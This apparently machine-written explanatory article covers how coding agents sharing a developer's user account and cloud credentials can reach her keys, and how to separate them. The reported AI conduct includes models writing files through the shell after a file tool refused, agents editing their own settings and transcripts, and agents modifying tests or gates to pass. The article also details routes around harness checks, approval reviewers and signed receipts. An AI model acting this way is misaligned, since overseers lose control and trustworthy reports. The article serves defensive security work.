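# Code-running AI agents that share a user account and cloud credentials: how the host is compromised and how to separate them

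## Operating-system users, cloud credentials and the agent that holds both

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program, called the agent harness, that carries out the model's requests to read files or run shell commands. The harness returns each result to the model, which then makes its next request. Because a shell can start any program, an agent with a shell can run arbitrary code. The operating system identifies that code by the user account it runs under when deciding whether it may open a given file, and the cloud provider identifies it by the credential sent with the request when deciding whether it may delete a given database.

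Suppose a developer opens a terminal in a project directory on her laptop and asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. Her user account holds several credentials as well as the project's code. A cloud profile, which is a file in her home directory, contains the keys that command-line tools use to call the cloud provider. An SSH key lets her log in to servers and push code. An `.env` file in the project contains the database password and the keys for a few outside services. Because she publishes the project's releases, the account also has a release-signing key, the private key whose signatures other people's machines accept as proof that a release came from her.

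The agent can read all of this, but for the failing test it needs at most the `.env` file. A passphrase on the SSH key or the signing key makes a copied key file useless on its own, but many developers keep the unlocked key in a helper process that will use it for any program run by the same user. An identity's reach is everything it can read, change or call, directly or through further credentials it finds. Here, the agent has the same reach as the developer.

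### What the kernel checks

The kernel, the core of the operating system, stores several numeric IDs with each process (a running program) to record whose account it runs under. The Linux manual page *credentials(7)* lists them. The real user ID determines who owns the process. The effective user ID determines what the process may do with shared resources such as shared memory. For files, Linux checks a filesystem user ID, which is normally the same as the effective user ID. Groups have similar IDs. These IDs, together with any special privileges, make up the operating-system identity of the process.

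A new process inherits its parent's user and group IDs. If the developer's terminal runs as user 1000, so do the harness she starts from it, the shell the harness starts, and the test runner and any installation script started from that shell. The exception is a program that an administrator has set up to run with its owner's identity instead of the caller's, such as `sudo`.

Each file has an owner and nine permission bits, in three groups of three for reading, writing and executing. According to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel compares the caller's effective user ID with that of the file's owner, and if the two match, the first group applies. The remaining groups cover members of the file's group and everybody else. Suppose the `.env` file belongs to user 1000 and only the owner may read or write it. Four processes try to open it:

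| Process | User ID | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's editor | 1000 | Change a setting | Allowed |
| A test runner that the agent started | 1000 | Run the failing test | Allowed |
| A script inside a package that the agent installed | 1000 | Send the password to a stranger | Allowed |
| A web server under its own account | 1001 | Any | Refused |

When a process asks to open a file, the kernel decides whether to allow it using only the file's name, the requested mode of access and the user the process runs as.

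Unix permissions of this sort are discretionary access control. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines controls as discretionary when the creator of an object may change them. A developer who removes the write permission from her own configuration file therefore doesn't prevent her agent from changing it, because code that runs as the owner can restore the permission. The paper's glossary also defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. The developer and her agent are one principal, so a log that records user IDs will show the agent's actions as hers.

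*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains why operating systems grant permissions to user accounts rather than to individual processes. An access list has to name its subjects, but processes come and go, so in practice administrators list user accounts, which persist. Miller, Yee and Shapiro knew of no access-list system that allowed individual processes to be separate subjects. Linux has since added ways for a single process to give up some of its rights, but someone has to turn them on.

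### What the cloud provider checks

Cloud providers check requests in broadly two ways. In the first, the client signs each request by computing a short code from the request and a secret key, and the provider verifies the code. In the second, the client attaches a token, a string the provider issued earlier that represents an identity until it expires. Passing either check shows that the sender had the key or token. The provider then looks up the identity's permissions and allows or refuses the call. The identity may be a person's account or an IAM role, which is a cloud identity with its own permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time.

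The cloud provider cannot reliably tell which program on the laptop sent a request. It receives a network address, but every program on the laptop shares that address. It usually also receives the name of the client software, but the client fills in that field itself. A request to delete a database looks the same whether the developer typed the command or the agent's script issued it. Temporary credentials limit how long a stolen secret works, but they do not separate one program on the laptop from another.

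Unlike a user ID, a cloud secret can also be used from another computer. A process can send a copy of the cloud profile elsewhere, and the copy will work unless the account's policy restricts where requests may come from. SSH keys and signing keys stored in ordinary files can be copied and used in the same way. A valid signature shows that someone used the private key, but not which program did.

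### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Miller and colleagues call authority ambient when a program uses it without selecting it. They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open for the right person. Their example is `open()`, the Unix call for opening a file, which succeeds or fails depending on who the caller is. The caller doesn't choose a credential to present.

A cloud request is different because it carries a credential. It better fits another model in the same paper, that of a key that any holder may copy and pass on. This difference matters little on the developer's machine, because the provider's command-line tool finds the profile in its usual place and uses it. A script that calls the tool has to name only the operation, so the authority is ambient in practice.

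This becomes dangerous when a program serves more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file, its permission allowed this, and the billing information was lost.

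The compiler used its own permissions to write to the billing file on behalf of a user who had no right to do so. Hardy doubted that making the compiler check file names would help, because the directory contained other sensitive files and somebody would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. He proposed using a capability, which is a reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, so the compiler would not need to use its own permissions to write the output.

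A coding agent is a deputy of this kind, but many more people can give it orders. It acts with the developer's authority while taking instructions, in effect, from every web page, issue comment and README file that the model reads. Hardy's compiler could not specify which authority it meant to use. An agent with a set of capabilities could, but it might still choose badly, because a language model makes the choice and a stranger's text can sway it. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that removing ambient authority helps programmers avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee that they will. For an agent, the more dependable benefit of a narrower grant is that a confused agent has less authority to misuse.

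### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Under the principle of least privilege, as Saltzer and Schroeder worded it, every program and every user should operate with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They defended it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accident or error, and added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. To fix the failing test, the agent needs to write in the project directory and run the test suite, perhaps against a throwaway database, but it doesn't need the release-signing key.

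Least privilege is about how much to grant. What makes the grant hold is another matter, and the usual standard for it comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and to write their own programs on it. Anderson's panel therefore assumed a malicious user with legitimate access to the machine. It proposed a reference monitor, which validates every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what is permissible for that user. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

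- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must invoke it on every reference, without exception.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson tried these on GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while it worked on a user's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

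Harnesses commonly have their own rules, such as a path check in the file tool, a list of permitted commands or a prompt that asks the user for approval. These application-level controls don't meet the first two requirements once the agent can run code under the same user ID as the harness. A script that opens a file directly bypasses the file tool's path check. If the harness keeps its settings in files the developer owns, the script can also edit those settings.

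*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four general-purpose assistants, OpenClaw and three similar systems, and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. It excluded coding agents, reasoning that they run in a more tightly controlled environment. That may be true of a hosted service, but it is a weak reason to exclude an agent that runs in a developer's own terminal, though only tests of deployed coding agents can settle how they behave.

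Not every agent is in this position. Anderson thought a secure query system could be built on the flawed machines of his day, as long as the system checked every reference to the data and its users could only submit queries. An agent with a few fixed tools and no way to run code resembles those users, and its harness could in principle do this checking, but that is no longer possible if the agent has a shell.

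The kernel comes closer to the standard. An unprivileged process cannot rewrite it, and every attempt to open a file goes through it. A trust boundary is a line that the kernel, a hypervisor or the cloud provider enforces and that the agent cannot change. The Linux kernel is still far larger than anything Anderson would have thought testable, and researchers keep finding flaws that let a process exceed its rights. More fundamentally, the kernel can enforce only the distinctions it records. If the developer and the agent share a user ID, ordinary file permissions do not separate them.

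### The threat model

The threat model assumes that the agent will eventually run code that does something the developer would not have allowed. A web page or an issue may contain text that the model follows as though the developer had written it (prompt injection). A package may contain hostile code, and its installation script can run before anybody has looked at it. Extensions for agents carry the same risk. Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 finding by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, of hundreds of malicious third-party skills (add-ons) for OpenClaw. The model may also go beyond the scope the developer intended, for instance by using an administrator's credential it came across to complete a stuck deployment. Or it may make a mistake, such as deleting the wrong directory.

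These cases differ in likelihood and in what happens afterwards. Hostile code, unlike a mistake, searches for keys and may cover its tracks. But the code can reach the same things in each case, because the kernel checks the same user ID and the provider verifies the same credential. A boundary that withstands deliberate attack will therefore also contain an overreaching model or a mistake.

A control that contains accidents does not necessarily stop an attacker. Anderson complained that designers had assumed a benign environment and built controls that could contain only accidents and errors. An instruction telling the agent to leave the `.env` file alone is a control of this kind. Pirch and colleagues note that, in the assistants they studied, only the model applies the guidance in instruction files, and later text can bypass it.

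### User account, host and cloud account

"Compromised" can mean quite different things when applied to a machine. In the developer's case, hostile code starts with control of one user account. It can read and change her files, stop her other programs, and edit the files her shell reads at start-up so that it runs again after the agent exits. It cannot read another account's private data or replace system programs.

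Root is the account with user ID 0, and as the Linux man-pages explain, it bypasses the permission restrictions on files. (Linux divides root's powers into units called capabilities, which have little in common with Hardy's.) Code that runs with root's full powers can read every account's files and rewrite the logs on the host. To gain root, code running in an ordinary account needs a flaw in the kernel or in a privileged program, or a configured convenience such as `sudo` without a password. On a single-user laptop, gaining root adds less than one might expect, because the ordinary account already holds the valuable keys. It matters much more where separate user accounts are the defence, since root can cross between them.

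An attacker's control of the cloud account depends on what the credential permits. A credential that can only read one storage bucket exposes that bucket. With an administrator credential, hostile code can create new identities and grant them permissions without becoming root on the laptop. Root on a machine gives no access to the cloud account if the machine neither stores a cloud credential nor can obtain one, for example from the instance metadata service (a local network address that issues credentials to programs on cloud machines). Reinstalling the laptop's operating system removes the attacker's code from the host, but a copied long-term key keeps working until somebody revokes it at the provider, and any identity the attacker created with it can remain after the key is revoked.

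## Why checks in the agent program do not protect the user's files and secrets

The failing test does not need the developer's cloud profile, which is in her home directory, outside the project. Suppose a comment on an issue nevertheless leads the model to try to read the profile. The model can use the harness's file tool or a program that the agent starts, but the harness can check the file access only when the model uses the file tool.

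The file tool is a function inside the harness. The model supplies a path, and a well-written version of the function works out the full path, follows any symbolic links (files that point to other files) and compares the result with the project directory. The profile lies outside that directory, so the function returns an error to the model, and the harness never calls the kernel to open the file.

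Suppose the model writes a short script into the project, which the file tool permits, and calls the shell tool to run it. The harness receives a command that names a file in the project and starts a shell, which runs the script. Both the shell and the script inherit the developer's user ID. The script makes its own system call to open the profile, and the kernel opens the file because the user IDs match. The harness takes no part in that call. It receives only what the script prints, and the script can send the keys over the network without printing anything.

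Even a bug-free path check makes no difference here, because it runs only when the model uses the file tool. A harness can also search each shell command for forbidden paths, but the command that starts the script doesn't have to mention the profile, and the script can assemble the path from pieces. To control which files the script opens, the harness needs a mechanism that applies to system calls, which on Linux means having the kernel enforce the rule.

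### Command allowlists and test runners

Some harnesses let the user list the commands that the agent may run without asking. Suppose the developer permits only listing files, searching text and running the project's tests. Because she permits neither a general shell nor Python, the agent no longer seems able to run its own scripts.

But the agent's job is to change code until the test passes. The test runner loads the test files and the code they test, and executes all of it under the developer's account. If the agent has added a line that opens the cloud profile, that line runs too. The harness doesn't detect the added line because it only compares the command with its list, and the command is unchanged. The change is in the files that the command loads.

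Stricter rules about the command's arguments don't help, for the same reason. Making the test files read-only doesn't help either, because the test runner also executes the code under test, which the agent has to edit. Build tools take their instructions from a build file in the project, package managers run installation scripts, and many code formatters and linters load plugins or configuration files that are programs. An agent that is allowed to edit those files and run the matching tool can run any code.

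Lists of forbidden commands are weaker still. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares coding agents with operating systems, points out that a rule against the usual deletion command does not cover a one-line Python program that deletes the same file. An allowlist avoids this problem only if none of the commands on it can start other code, and several utilities that look harmless have options that do. Even a command that only displays files will display the cloud profile unless the harness also checks its arguments.

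An allowlist can work if the permitted commands never execute anything the agent can write. The agent could then answer questions about the code, but it couldn't run the failing test. The developer could also read every change before she approves a test run, which protects her if she recognises the harmful line and also reads any package the agent has added.

### Tests on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI

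Pirch and colleagues did not test coding agents, but Li and colleagues tested three that run in a terminal: Anthropic's Claude Code (version 2.1.289), OpenAI's Codex CLI (0.160.0) and Google's Gemini CLI (0.62.0). Each run started in a fresh container (an isolated environment with its own files) that had no route to the internet. They ran each program non-interactively, giving it its task on the command line, and connected all three to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol.

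The researchers used two main kinds of run. In a scripted run, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which shows what the harness blocks regardless of the model's choices. In a real-model run, the model chose its own actions, and the researchers repeated each combination five times. They judged the outcome from the state of the container because a tool's output can be wrong. For example, one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused.

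They tested the permission modes separately. The modes are default, edits and bypass, in rising order of what the agent may do without approval.

| Attempt | Default mode | Edits mode | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file outside the workspace | Codex CLI's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt held | Same as default | A shell command succeeded under all three; only Gemini CLI's file tool refused |
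| Change the agent's own settings file | None succeeded | Gemini CLI only, 5 of 5 runs | All three, 5 of 5 runs each |
| Write outside the workspace from a sub-agent (a second agent that the first one starts) | Same result as its parent, 15 of 15 runs | Same result as its parent, 15 of 15 runs | Same result as its parent, 15 of 15 runs |

The file-write results come from scripted runs, which are deterministic. Shell commands can be expected to succeed in bypass mode, since the user has chosen to give up approvals. Gemini CLI is more informative because its file tool still refused in bypass mode, even when the path went through a parent directory or a symbolic link, so its developers evidently meant the check to apply in that mode. In all five real-model runs, the model completed its task by writing the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

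In default and edits modes, Codex CLI used a kernel sandbox, in which the kernel further limits the programs the agent starts. Claude Code asked for approval. Nobody was there to give it in these runs, so the result shows that the harness waits for permission before such a write, but doesn't measure how often a busy developer would grant it.

Network access followed the same pattern as the file writes. In scripted runs, a shell command reached an internal host under all three agents, although the built-in web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI did check the host. With a real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the host in five of five runs and Gemini CLI's in one of five, while Claude Code's did not attempt it in any of the five. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to what each harness gives the model, such as its system prompt and choice of tools, though they did not separate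 these factors. Claude Code's result therefore reflects the model's choices, and a different prompt might change it.

A harness may keep its permission rules in its settings files, so an agent that can edit them might grant itself permissions for a later session. Li and colleagues showed that the agents could write these files, but not that the harnesses then adopted the changes. Two of the agents could also rewrite their own session transcripts.

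The researchers also found that, under all three harnesses, one process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and they often include API keys. When the researchers asked a real model to read such a secret, it printed the value in all five runs under Codex CLI and in four out of five under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI, the model masked the value every time before printing it, but the harness would not have stopped it from printing the full secret.

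The tests cover one model and three products at fixed versions, and the researchers chose the mechanisms rather than sampling them. Five successes in five runs are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as low as 57 per cent. Li and colleagues tested whether a boundary holds and report no attack success rates. Their wider claim, that agents lack 65 of 116 operating-system mechanisms, is based largely on analysis of documentation and design, so it is less well supported than the experimental results, which cover 25 of the 116.

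### What code running as the user can reach

Besides the developer's files, code that runs as her can reach many of the secrets that her running programs hold.

Developers often put API keys in environment variables to keep them out of project files. Linux exposes each process's starting environment in a file under `/proc`, a directory of information about running processes. A harness can remove its own API key from the environment of the shells it starts, but this achieves little if a script in one of those shells can read the key from the harness's file under `/proc`. Values that a program sets after it starts do not appear in its file, as Li and colleagues discovered while building their tests.

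A program that has unlocked a password or logged in to a service also holds the secret in its memory. The manual page *ptrace(2)* describes a system call, used by debuggers to implement breakpoints, that lets one process observe and control another and read and change its memory. Under the traditional rules, a process may attach to almost any other process with the same user ID. According to a proposed addition to that manual page, posted to the Linux kernel mailing list (LKML), other operations, such as reading another process's environment through `/proc`, require the same sort of permission, and security modules can restrict it.

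Some secrets stay inside a helper program. For SSH, `ssh-agent` holds the developer's unlocked private key and listens on a local socket, a special file through which programs on the same machine exchange messages. A program sends data to `ssh-agent` and gets back a signature without receiving the key. The socket's permissions admit only the developer's account, and `ssh-agent` can get the connecting program's user ID from the kernel. A script that her AI agent starts passes both checks, just as her terminal does. She can load a key with an option that requires confirmation for each use, but this is not the default.

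### Exceptions to same-user access

The harness cannot stop code running as the developer from reaching her secrets, but the operating system and some hardware protect certain secrets even from programs running under her account.

On Linux, a security module called Yama can restrict which processes may attach to which. In its usual restricted setting, a process may attach only to its own descendants, unless the target has named it as a permitted debugger. Stricter settings allow only administrators to attach, or forbid attaching entirely. The usual setting stops an agent's script from reading the memory of a browser or password manager that the developer opened earlier. The script can still read that program's initial environment variables, because Yama restricts only attaching and the kernel treats reading the environment as a lesser kind of access. Yama also doesn't restrict access to files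 or sockets. The script can even start a new copy of a cloud command-line tool, attach to it as a descendant, and read the credential that the tool loads.

A program can also mark itself as non-dumpable, which stops other ordinary processes of the same user from attaching to it or reading its environment. The kernel usually protects programs that start with extra privileges in the same way. On Linux, `ssh-agent` marks itself as non-dumpable, so a script cannot read the unlocked key from its memory. While `ssh-agent` runs, however, the script can still connect to its socket and request signatures. Most programs, including many that load API keys, never mark themselves as non-dumpable.

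The macOS keychain, Apple's store for passwords and keys, can distinguish between applications that run under the same user account. An item can carry a list of applications that may read it, and macOS asks the user before giving the item to any other application. This protects a password saved by a mail program from an unrelated script. The protection is weaker if the list includes a general command-line tool, because a script can run the tool and collect its output. Permission for one script can also extend to others that use the same interpreter, such as Python, because macOS recognises the interpreter rather than the script. A user who chooses "always allow" to stop repeated prompts makes the exception permanent. The keychain does not protect a cloud profile or an `.env` file stored on disk as plain text.

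A private key can instead be stored in hardware, such as a USB security key or a protected chip in the laptop, that computes signatures without releasing the key. Even root cannot copy such a key by reading a file or a program's memory, but any program that can send requests to the device may still be able to use the key. Requiring a touch for each signature limits how often this can happen, but a simple device has no screen to show what the developer is approving. A script could submit its own request just when she expects to touch the device for a push. Hardware that protects a login also doesn't necessarily protect the session that follows, since many cloud tools save the resulting token in an ordinary file, and a copy of that token works until it expires.

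Code running as the developer can read most of her stored secrets and can use many of the others while she is logged in. It is still worthwhile to keep a secret where such code cannot read it, above all a release-signing key, because a thief who has copied a key can go on using it after the developer has cleaned the machine.

### Bugs in harnesses, leaking skills and the Nx compromise

The harness's own checks can also fail to work as intended. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the security record of the assistant OpenClaw. The project published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and the paper covers the 446 for which scannable vulnerable code could be recovered. Of these, 77 concerned ways around authorization, 31 concerned paths that escaped the directory meant to contain them, and 30 concerned command injection.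 Another 16 came from incomplete blocklists, and 15 came from code that followed symbolic links when it should not have.

Many of these are failures of the same kind of check the file tool makes. Zhang and colleagues also observe that every stage of the agent program, from the code that assembles the prompt to the permission gate, runs with the privileges of the user who launched it. An error in any stage can therefore expose the user's whole account, because there is no internal boundary to contain it.

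The researchers then used the 229 advisories published before April to write rules to detect such flaws automatically, and tested the rules on the 217 that followed. With its standard rules, the code scanner Semgrep flagged a file involved in the later fix in 21.7 per cent of these 217 cases. Adding the new rules raised this to 66.8 per cent, and raised the figure for CodeQL, another scanner, from 13.8 to 75.1 per cent. Results were much poorer on OpenClaw's current code, where a single reviewer examined 50 findings and judged only 6 to be correct. Incomplete lists remained hard to detect, because code with a missing entry looks correct unless one knows what the list should contain.

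Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor was that it be small enough to analyse completely. OpenClaw's repository had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files in June 2026, and 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries each failed to finish within four hours. Only a small part of that code decides permissions, but all the code in the running agent has the same privileges, so an auditor cannot safely ignore the rest. The study covers one project, and the advisories cover only bugs that people found and reported, so the study doesn't show how many bugs remain or whether coding agents have fewer.

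Agents also run code that neither the user nor the harness's developers wrote. Skills, for example, combine written instructions for the model with scripts for it to run. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace. The researchers filtered the sample by searching text and code for signs of credential handling, then ran the remaining 3,156 skills in containers with Claude Code. Each container held mock credentials, marked to trace any leak back to the skill. They ran each skill three times on its advertised task and three times with hostile instructions hidden in content it processed.

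Three reviewers examined the suspicious cases, which left 520 skills, or 3.1 per cent of the sample. They judged 437 careless and 83 malicious. One malicious skill offered weather forecasts while its script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an outside address. In many agent frameworks, such a script can read environment variables, `.env` files and cloud profiles because it runs locally with the agent's privileges. Chen and colleagues, like Miller and colleagues before them, call this ambient authority.

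Debugging messages accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 leak issues in the carelessly written skills. A developer prints a token while testing a script and forgets to remove the line. If she ran the script herself, the token would appear only in her terminal, but a harness passes the script's output to the model. From there the token may reach the model's provider, a saved transcript or anyone who can get the model to repeat it. A path check in the file tool cannot prevent this, because the script has already read the secret.

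The 520 skills include 107 whose authors had left credentials in the published code, which mainly endangers the authors, so the figure is not a count of skills that steal the user's keys. The filter could also have missed some leaks, because it followed credentials only within a single function and covered only Python and JavaScript in detail. The sample came from one marketplace, and the study did not record how many people had installed each skill.

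Ordinary software packages carry the same risk. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, on the npm package registry. Their installation script searched the machine for credentials and uploaded what it found to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. The script also looked for AI command-line agents and tried to use them to find valuable files, starting them with options that turned off their permission prompts.

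The attack did not depend on an agent to install the package, since people and build servers install packages the same way. But if an agent had installed it, the harness would have received a routine installation command. The attackers' use of the agents also shows that answering permission prompts carefully is not enough, because any program that runs as the developer can start a new copy of her agent in its most permissive mode, whatever settings she chose for her own session.

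### Approval prompts and model-based reviewers

Harness developers can reply that no control is perfect and that theirs stop much of the harm in practice. A user who sees an unexpected request to read her cloud profile can refuse it. Some harnesses also have a second model review an action before running it. This review can account for what a script is likely to do, which a fixed list of commands cannot.

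Some evidence suggests that such reviewers are usable. Li and colleagues tested those in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failed model reply, including empty replies and dropped connections. Both reviewers blocked the action in every case, after one to three minutes of retries. On harmless actions, Codex CLI's reviewer approved 30 of 30 and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. Codex CLI's reviewer used about 6,000 input tokens per action, and Claude Code's used between 30,000 and 180,000.

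Li and colleagues did not try to get a harmful action approved, so their results don't measure how often dangerous actions get through, but they do show where an attacker might try. Both reviewers read the text of the proposed action, which the agent writes. Codex CLI's reviewer also reads tool output and the agent's justification, so a stranger's text that has misled the agent can also reach the reviewer. With a human reviewer, the approval prompt may show only the command that runs the tests, while the harmful line is in a file that the command loads.

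Prompts and reviewers probably still make harm rarer, especially harm from mistakes, because a mistaken command to delete the wrong directory is not disguised. But they do not limit the damage from an action that gets through, which can reach everything the developer's account can reach. Suppose a reviewer catches 99 of every 100 hostile actions. If an attacker makes 200 independent attempts across many users, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again.

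Removing the agent's access to the cloud profile may not reduce the number of hostile actions, but none of them can then read the profile unless the attacker also breaks the boundary that protects it. The agent never needed the profile for the failing test, so removing access does not hinder that work. Approval remains useful for actions that the agent must be able to perform, such as pushing a change to the project's repository. File permissions can determine whether the agent may use the key for that push, but someone still has to judge whether the change is good.

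## Signing keys, policies and logs within the agent's reach

When the developer approves a change, another machine may have to act on her approval. Suppose that after each test run, her harness writes a receipt containing the commit's hash (a code computed from its exact contents), the time and the words "tests passed, human approved". The harness signs the receipt with a private key stored in a file in her home directory. Her company's release server has the matching public key and deploys any commit that arrives with a valid receipt.

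The key file belongs to user 1000, so a script that the agent starts can read it. The script can then write and sign the same statement about a commit that failed its tests or that the developer never looked at. The release server deploys the commit because the signature is valid.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a receipt proves that someone able to use the private key signed exactly those bytes, and that the text hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the harness was the signer. Because the program that signed the receipt also chose its wording, the release server can't conclude that the tests ran, that the developer saw a prompt or that the time is right.

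Verifying a signature confirms that the signer signed, not that the signer was right, as Ghosh (2026) observes in *PCM*, a protocol for messages between AI agents. Similarly, a trusted key's signature does not show that a model or a policy program ran correctly, according to *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026), which describes signed receipts for policy decisions.

Beshane's verifier requires a public key that the auditor obtained separately, because if the release server took the key from the receipt, the agent could generate a new key pair and include its own public key.

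Policy files raise a similar problem. If the agent deletes a rule requiring a second reviewer for each release, the harness will check the edited policy and sign an accurate record that the policy allowed the release. Beshane's records include a hash of the policy's source text, so a verifier that already knows the expected hash can detect the edit.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Many logging designs link their records so that later changes can be detected. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 400 of 1,000 records a failed test. Changing "failed" to "passed" changes that entry's hash, so it no longer matches the copy stored in entry 401. But a program that can write to the log can also recompute every hash from entry 400 to the end, making the chain consistent again.

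A Merkle tree hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single root. In a log of 100,000 records, a verifier can check one record against the root using only about 17 other hashes. Signing the root protects the log only from attackers who lack the key. Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree over 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro, and an attacker with the key could sign an altered history about as quickly.

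The altered history can be detected only by comparing it with something the attacker couldn't alter, such as an old log root that somebody else kept. If one party can replace the key, the log and the verifier's settings together, there is nothing left to compare it with. Beshane excludes this case, describing it as an adversary with root access who also replaces the code. On the developer's laptop, an ordinary script can replace all of these without root access if the verifier also runs there under her account, because that account owns the key, the log, the settings and often the harness's program files.

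### Copying the key, using it and misleading the signer

Moving the key out of the home directory helps, but how much depends on what the agent can still ask the signer to do.

| Arrangement | Can the agent copy the key? | Can it have any text signed? | Can it have a false test result signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key file that the developer owns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware module or cloud key service that her account may call | No | Yes | Yes |
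| Signing service under another account that accepts the harness's results | No | No | Yes |
| Signing service under another account that obtains results independently | No | No | Only by making the tests meaningless |

The damage from a copied key depends on what the key signs. In PCM, a single key signs messages, grants of authority and the state of the log, so according to Ghosh, a thief who gets the key can forge all three with any timestamp. A receiver that learns of the leak has to remove the key, which invalidates the legitimate signatures along with the forged ones.

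If the signing key is kept in a hardware module or a cloud key service, the agent cannot copy it but can still get the module or service to sign a false receipt. Once the agent loses access, it cannot get more signatures, but the receipts it already has remain valid, and the release server cannot distinguish them from the harness's own.

The developer could instead run a signing service under another user account and have it write the receipts itself, so that callers cannot submit their own text. But if the service relies on the harness for the test result, the agent can still report that failed tests passed. The service would then sign a false receipt, even though the key is safe and the service is working as designed.

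The signer therefore has to run under an identity that the agent cannot use. It also has to observe directly what it attests, or get that information from another program outside the agent's control.

### Running the tests away from the agent and the key

PCM records this distinction. An agent's tool calls go through a signer, which holds the keys and keeps an append-only log. If the agent runs tests and reports the result, the signer marks the record as the agent's own report, and no receiver will treat a claim as proven on that record alone. If a separate program, the executor, runs the tests, it reports to the signer over its own authenticated connection, and the resulting record can prove the claim. Ghosh assumes that the agent can neither read the signer's keys nor write to its log. A deployment can meet this assumption by running the signer as another user, on another host or in another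 trust domain.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which were lies, such as altered records, replayed messages and approvals of some other request. PCM accepted 10 of the lies, while a receiver that checked only the signer's signature accepted 643. All 72 claims that rested on the agent's own report remained unproven. However, Ghosh devised the categories of lie, and the signer and executor ran in-process during the benchmark instead of as separate services. The results therefore support PCM's rules for reading evidence, but the benchmark didn't test the separation those rules depend on.

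In the 10 lies that PCM accepted, the evidence was genuine but out of date. For example, a sender cited a test suite's earlier pass after the code had changed and the suite had failed. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) describes a system whose receipts address this by including a digest of the tested code. Hua built the system and runs it alone, organising coding agents across six software projects. A verifier on a host outside the agent's sandbox checks the work and signs a receipt. The receipt also covers the repository, the starting commit and the test environment, and it expires within an hour.

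Hua then tested whether the system would accept invalid receipts. The system rejected receipts that had altered contents or the wrong key, had expired, were presented for a different starting commit or environment, or were for code that had changed after signing. It accepted the unmodified original. No agent in these tests tried to reach the verifier and obtain a valid receipt.

That omission matters because Hua's verifier has to execute code and tests that the agent wrote. The checks and the publication of results share one virtual machine and one system user, and the scheduler holds an administrator token. If the tests run as the user who owns the signing key, the agent's code has the same access to the key there as the script had on the developer's laptop. Hua's records do not describe how the system isolates the tests from the key, and Hua lists this as an open question, not an observed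 weakness.

SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, requires that user-defined build steps have no access to the signing material. By Hua's own assessment, the system's separation is weaker than SLSA's Build Level 3. For the developer's release server, SLSA's requirement means running the tests under one identity and signing the result under another, with neither available to the agent.

Hua's design also has a policy gap, because the listed receipt fields do not identify the set of checks or the verifier's version. If nothing else ties them to the receipt, the agent could present a receipt issued before a stricter policy took effect, as long as the code and environment had not changed and the hour had not run out.

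Separation also does not fix a weak test suite. Ghosh notes that test programs accept options that select no tests and still report success, and that they read configuration files from a directory the agent may have written to. Hua reports that agents in the pipeline modified tests or gates, which led to a list of protected files. A receipt for "tests passed" is therefore more trustworthy if the tests come from a version of the project that the agent could not edit.

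### Approvals tied to an action

The signer should also check any "human approved" claim itself by asking the developer directly, for instance on her phone, and showing her what she is approving. If she answers in the harness's own prompt instead, her answer reaches the signer through a program that runs under the same account as the agent, and a script could send that answer without her.

The signer then has to record what she approved, because a genuine approval can be cited for a different action. In an early draft of PCM, an approval record alone was enough to prove that a person had approved something. An agent could label a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", have a person approve it, and later cite the approval as though it covered a refund. PCM now requires three linked records: the approval, the request it answered and the policy decision about the tool call. In the benchmark,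 however, a receiver could still accept a person's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one. Ghosh added a check that the approval covers the request in the message.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for agent logs, similarly recommends that in production an approval carry a signature or token that ties the approver's identity to the specific action, since an approver's name stored as text is easy to invent. The developer should approve a particular commit hash for a particular release, and the release server should compare both with what it is about to deploy.

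### Receipts from a policy checker and from the receiving service

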